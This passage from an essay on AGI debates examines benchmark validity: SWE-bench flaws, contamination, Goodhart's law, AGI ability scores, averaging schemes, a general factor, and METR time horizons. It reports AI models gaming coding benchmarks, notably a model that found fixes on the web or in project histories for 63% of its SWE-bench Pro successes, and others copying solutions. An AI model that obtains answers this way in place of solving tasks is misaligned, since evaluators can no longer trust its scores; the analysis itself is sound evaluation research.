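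Searle assumes that the machine behaves perfectly, so no Turing test could refute his argument. Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2019 that they went "one step further" than Searle, because they denied that a computer could even reproduce human conversational *behaviour*. Fluent machines are therefore evidence against their argument but not against Searle's.

In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith said that machines have no intentions, and that most people would notice this from the way a machine responded in a changing conversation. People can test the second claim, and it turned out to be wrong in short typed conversations. The first claim could still be true. But Landgrebe and Smith define AGI by performance, and if a lack of intentions need not show in what a machine says or does, it cannot support their conclusion that machines will never perform as well as people. The same goes for their claims that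 machines have no identity and no experience of life.

Brunet suggests that in such cases anyone who claims a hidden difference between two systems should explain how it would affect their behaviour, and he does so in his own conjecture. People have to live with the consequences of what they say, while an operator can restore a machine to an earlier state. Brunet expects that if a machine knows this and acts on it, people who deal with it for long enough will notice that it lacks the caution and commitment of someone with something to lose. He admits that the conjecture fails if a machine can easily fake these signs. To test it, he proposes separately varying whether a machine can be reset and whether it believes it can be.

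## How progress towards AGI should be measured

A test can settle disputes about machines only if it measures the ability its users want to know about. Psychologists call the degree to which a test does this its construct validity. In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith argued that the leading AI benchmarks, the standard tasks developers use to compare models, lack construct validity. If they are right, rising benchmark scores are weak evidence that AI is approaching general intelligence.

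### Flawed tests and leaked answers

Their main example is SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. Each task gives a model a real bug report from open-source software and the code from before the bug was fixed. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests, which check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks to remove bad ones. The 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified.

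In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, of which 59.4% had serious flaws. Landgrebe and Smith quote this figure correctly, but it applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because its model o3 had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts. The 82 tasks found to have serious flaws make up 16.4% of the full set.

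Most of the flaws also made scores too low. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution, such as a function with a name that the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out, so in either case a model could repair the fault and still fail. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so their slow progress by then was weak evidence of their limits.

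Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, has the opposite effect, because it lets the model score well from memory. To look for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their official solutions. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the task did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about that parameter from a later version of the software.

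A benchmark score alone does not show how much of a model's performance comes from ability and how much from memorised answers. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a quarter of a benchmark and can solve 60% of the remaining, unfamiliar tasks. It scores 25% + 0.75 × 60%, or 70%. A more capable model that has memorised nothing but can solve 70% of unfamiliar tasks gets the same score.

### What happened to SWE-bench Pro

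OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models scored about 23% when it was released. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, that score comes from 731 public tasks, taken from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on them. Landgrebe and Smith wrongly attribute it to private code that no model could have seen. On 276 tasks that do come from private code, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 17.8% and GPT-5 14.9%. These lower scores would have helped Landgrebe and Smith's case, although the private tasks may simply be harder. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that difficulty also explains part of the gap between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

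The 23% figure is now badly out of date. In October 2026, Scale Labs' public leaderboard, which omitted the newest models, had Muse Spark 1.1 in first place with 61.5% and GPT-5.4 in second with 59.1%. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro Leaderboard* (2026) lists a developer-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. Developer-reported scores are not comparable with Scale Labs' scores, because developers choose their own software for connecting a model to the tasks. The test setup can affect a score as much as the choice of model does. GPT-5, which scored 23.3% at the benchmark's release, has 41.8% on the later Scale Labs leaderboard, where it is listed with a high reasoning setting. Scale Labs also gave some models 50 steps and a limited budget, and others 250 steps and no spending limit.

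SWE-bench Pro soon had the same problems as its predecessor. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew the company's recommendation of the benchmark. A review that relied mainly on AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

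OpenAI also reports that the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of these had lax tests that accepted incomplete work. In others, the model may have guessed the hidden requirements, remembered the answer or looked it up.

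Looking up answers turned out to be common. Cursor, which makes programming tools, examined how Claude Opus 4.8 solved SWE-bench Pro tasks (Hyrax, 2026). In 63% of its successes, the model had found the fix on the web or in the project's history. When Cursor blocked those sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from project histories.

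The score in Cursor's experiment fell much less than the 63% might suggest. Tasks with looked-up answers had contributed about 55 points to the original score, but closing the sources lowered it by only 14. The model could therefore solve many of those tasks without looking up the answers, although it may have remembered some from training. Landgrebe and Smith are right that the published scores exaggerated what models could do, but a score of 73.0% under stricter conditions is hard to explain without a large real improvement since the release.

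### When a measure becomes a target

Landgrebe and Smith see these problems as examples of a general pattern, Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The usual version of the law, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Developers want high scores, and some ways of raising a score do not improve the ability it is meant to measure.

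This can happen without contamination, as on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous answers from two models. Landgrebe and Smith describe research which found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good, but chance makes each rating vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. Landgrebe and Smith's reference for this research leads to an unrelated paper, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) also describes how selective reporting distorted the website's rankings.

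Outsiders can rarely be sure that a high score on a test of knowledge is genuine. Landgrebe and Smith cite an experiment in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Some commercial models could supply the missing option, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in their training data. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no method of detecting such contamination works reliably in all circumstances.

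Landgrebe and Smith accept that a faulty test cannot show that an ability is absent, and that models have continued to improve on tests designed to resist contamination. They do not claim that bad benchmarks prove their case. Their claim is that a high score on a fixed benchmark cannot, "by construction", show that a model will cope when conditions change. This is true if "show" means "guarantee". But a student who does well in last year's examination will probably do well in this year's, and a high benchmark score can be the same kind of evidence if the benchmark's tasks resemble later ones closely enough.

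Even without cheating, a benchmark becomes less useful as scores approach the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, so a better model could gain at most two percentage points. Testers therefore have to keep writing new tasks, both to measure further progress and to prevent cheating.

### Ten abilities in place of one

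Even with better tasks, researchers would still have to decide what to measure. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's results on many mental tests vary together. Each ability contributes up to 10 points to an "AGI score" out of 100.

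| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In August 2026 the project's website still gave scores for only these two models, so the total of 57% does not show how the best systems at the end of that year would score. Anyone can score a newer model, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples instead of relying on a fixed set of questions. To guard against contamination, they advise assessors to rephrase questions or use similar ones. However, because assessors can use different questions, they may give the same model different scores.

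The zeros for storing memories come from tests such as asking a model about a conversation from the day before. Developers can partly make up for this weakness by giving a model a very long input containing everything it might need. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they fail when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. But people also make up for poor memories, for example by keeping diaries. If AGI means the ability to do a range of work, a workaround that succeeds should count, and a test lasting several weeks would show whether the workaround succeeds.

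Tests designed for people may also measure something different in machines. A person who can repeat a long string of digits tends to have a good working memory, which also helps with reasoning. A simple program can repeat a million digits but cannot reason. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by testing each ability in several ways, but they cannot assume that a task measures the same ability in a model as in a person.

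Choosing the weights also requires judgement. Natural speech and fluent conversation together count for only 3 of the 100 points, although other parts of the test also involve language. A machine that spoke too awkwardly for anyone to converse with it could therefore score 97. Landgrebe and Smith would not call such a machine an AGI, because they treat conversation as a necessary condition.

### How to combine uneven abilities

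Adding up the points lets strengths compensate for weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could then appear general while completely lacking an essential ability. Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, each average is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic average. With p = −1, it is the harmonic average, which a single low score can pull down sharply. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric average, the nth root of the product of all n scores.

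Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 10% on the tenth. The three averages are:

- *Arithmetic:* (9 × 90 + 10) / 10 = 82%.
- *Geometric:* 90^0.9 × 10^0.1 ≈ 72%.
- *Harmonic:* 10 / (9/90 + 1/10) = 50%.

Fourati's own measure averages Mₚ over all p from −1 to 1, which gives about 70% in this case. GPT-5's result is much further below its arithmetic average because one of its ten scores is zero.

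| System | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine abilities at 90%, one at 10% | 82% | 72% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati's arithmetic average for GPT-5 is one point higher than the 57% above. The 16% depends on how Fourati treats zeros. A geometric average is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the choice of number has a large effect. With the ten scores in the earlier table, replacing GPT-5's zero with 0.0001% gives a geometric average of about 15%, while replacing it with 1% gives 39%. No test of memory is accurate enough to distinguish a score of 0.0001% from a score of 1%.

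Fourati supports the new measure by pointing out that its scores are close to some other results. GPT-5 scores 24% on it, which is closer than 58% to the model's 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4 scores 7%, which is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things, and a harder or easier benchmark would have given a different match.

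Which average is best depends on how a task uses the abilities. If a job needs all ten at once, the weakest may determine the result. If a worker can choose jobs or use one ability in place of another, the arithmetic average is a better guide. The strictest averages go too far as measures of general intelligence. A blind person who scored zero for visual processing would have a harmonic average of zero, however capable they were in every other way. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a single total can hide a severe weakness, and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside it.

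### Whether one factor lies behind the scores

A profile would be unnecessary if all the scores rose and fell together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and suggested a common cause, general intelligence or *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used principal component analysis to look for a similar pattern in language models. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation among test-takers.

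One component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores among 19 models on five benchmarks in knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, compared with the usual 40% to 60% for people. Other studies also find a strong common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Krakauer cites an earlier study of 591 models in which the figure was 66%.

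Such a factor need not be an ability. The following invented scores show how steady progress can produce one.

| Model | Year | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 2025 | 90 | 80 |
| 4 | 2025 | 80 | 90 |

Across all four models, scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.95, and one component accounts for 97% of the variation. Yet within each year, the model that does better on one test does worse on the other, so the common factor here mostly reflects the date. Krakauer recognises this problem and adds that models may also resemble each other because they learn from much the same texts.

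Size is another possible explanation, since larger models tend to do better on almost everything. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies appears to be a stand-in for size, and built a statistical model in which size influences several separate abilities, which in turn influence the scores. This model fitted a large collection of results better than the usual factor model and no longer needed the dominant factor. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original data more accurately than methods that extract abilities without allowing for errors in the scores.

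The common factor may be weakening. Krakauer found that it accounted for 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that newer models have become more specialised, with some particularly good at long chains of reasoning. But the later group contained only four models, too few to establish a change. Scores near the top of a benchmark also vary little, which can weaken correlations between benchmarks even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

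If benchmark scores share a strong common factor, a new model that does well on a few tests will probably do well on similar ones. It also means that ten high scores provide much less evidence than ten independent results would. But a strong common factor is not evidence that AGI is near. Correlations do not show how high an ability is, since a group of very weak models could have a strong common factor and so could a group of superhuman ones. They also do not show that a model will do well at things the benchmarks leave out, such as remembering a client's wishes for a month or noticing that a speaker is upset.

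### Tests closer to real work

Some evaluators avoid the question of which abilities matter by testing whether models can do jobs. METR, an organisation that assesses AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. In 2025 METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

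The curve has roughly this form, where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take people an hour, though the model itself may finish them in minutes. Suppose it also succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take people 12 minutes. The curve fitted to these results would then put its success rate at only 20% for five-hour tasks, and at 99% only for tasks that take people about 17 seconds or less. A one-hour time horizon therefore does not mean that the model can be left alone for an hour.

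Time horizons put very different tasks on a common, easily understood scale with no upper limit. But a one-hour horizon in programming does not imply a one-hour horizon in nursing or negotiation. Testers also need tasks long enough for the best models to fail, and timing people on tasks that take weeks is expensive. Landgrebe and Smith could add that most of the tasks have fixed goals and clear success criteria, unlike much of human life.

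Automatic tests can also miss what makes work good. Senior SWE-Bench, another programming benchmark, checks whether a model's code passes its tests and then whether it meets a quality standard, for instance by avoiding needless code and following the project's usual practices. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gives these results.

| Model | Passes the tests | Also meets the quality standard |
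|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first when only the tests are scored, but last when quality is scored too. This lends some support to Landgrebe and Smith's complaint that AI often writes code without regard for the design of the surrounding software. They still consider language models very effective for programming if people review the results carefully.

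The quality of an answer is harder to grade automatically than whether code passes its tests. Landgrebe and Smith cite research which found that language models grading answers favour longer ones, and that citations and formatting influence their grades whether or not the content is correct. A benchmark that relies on such graders therefore needs people to check at least a sample of the grades.

### Tests that rival positions could accept

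Landgrebe and Smith call for testers to continually renew their tests with material from outside a model's training data. Private tasks would reduce contamination, but new tasks can be harder as well as less familiar, which made the low first scores on SWE-bench Pro difficult to interpret. Testing people on the same old and new tasks would help separate the two effects. If a model's score fell from 90% to 70% on the new tasks while the human score fell from 80% to 75%, the new tasks would seem slightly harder for everyone, and most of the model's remaining loss would probably come from their unfamiliarity. If both scores fell by the same amount, the test would provide no evidence that the model copes with change worse than people do.

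Landgrebe and Smith's argument about conversation implies a different test. People with real aims, such as arranging care for a parent or settling a quarrel with a neighbour, could speak to a machine repeatedly over several weeks, while others with similar aims spoke to a person. Researchers would record how well each conversation served its purpose, and how often speakers had to repeat themselves, simplify what they said or correct a misunderstanding. No study can cover conversations of every length, but this one would come much closer to Landgrebe and Smith's criteria than existing tests, which mostly last minutes.

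Majumdar's relational definition of AGI requires any claim about a result to specify the tasks, their weights, the standard of success and the resources available. The change in GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Pro shows why these details matter. Snorkel AI (2026), which runs Senior SWE-Bench, reports costs as well as scores, and gives separate success rates for a single attempt, for all three of three attempts, and for at least one of three. If each attempt independently succeeds 60% of the time, a model solves about 22% of tasks on all three attempts and 94% on at least one. A company that wanted software to run unsupervised would care about the 22%, while a researcher who could check every answer might care more about the 94%.

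Goldfeder and colleagues, who want to replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, would measure progress mainly by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Testers would have to record performance at several stages of learning, because the ranking of systems can change as they learn. One model might reach 70% after 10 examples and never improve, while another needs 1,000 examples but reaches 95%. Chollet would also want to know how much each model knew at the start, which is another reason to use tasks that did not exist when developers trained the models.

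Van Rooij and colleagues, who doubt that AI systems resemble human minds at all, would need to see individual answers, not just a total score. Two test-takers who each get 80 of 100 questions right might miss the same 20 or a different 20. The total is enough for someone who wants the work done, but a psychologist who wants a model of human thinking needs to know whether the system's errors match people's.

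Much of this could fit into one study. An independent body could write new tasks each year, including long spoken conversations, keep them secret until use, and give them to people and machines with the same time and tools. It could publish a profile of abilities, learning curves and costs instead of a single score. The rival camps could then agree on what the machines had done, though they would still weight the results differently. Aguilera Briones's concern about who controls the definition would also apply to who chose the tasks. The study would be expensive because it would need paid participants and experts to write and grade the tasks.

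Landgrebe and Smith may not accept even a test of reliability under lasting change, because they are confident that developers would learn to optimise for any such test. Yet in the same paper they predict that machines will fail tests that resist optimisation. If no such test is possible, nobody can check the prediction. A partial solution is to use each set of tasks once and vary the format as well as the content, so that developers have little to optimise for except general ability. Landgrebe and Smith would also have to say in advance how small a gap between machines and people would count against their view. Otherwise they could attribute any success to optimisation.
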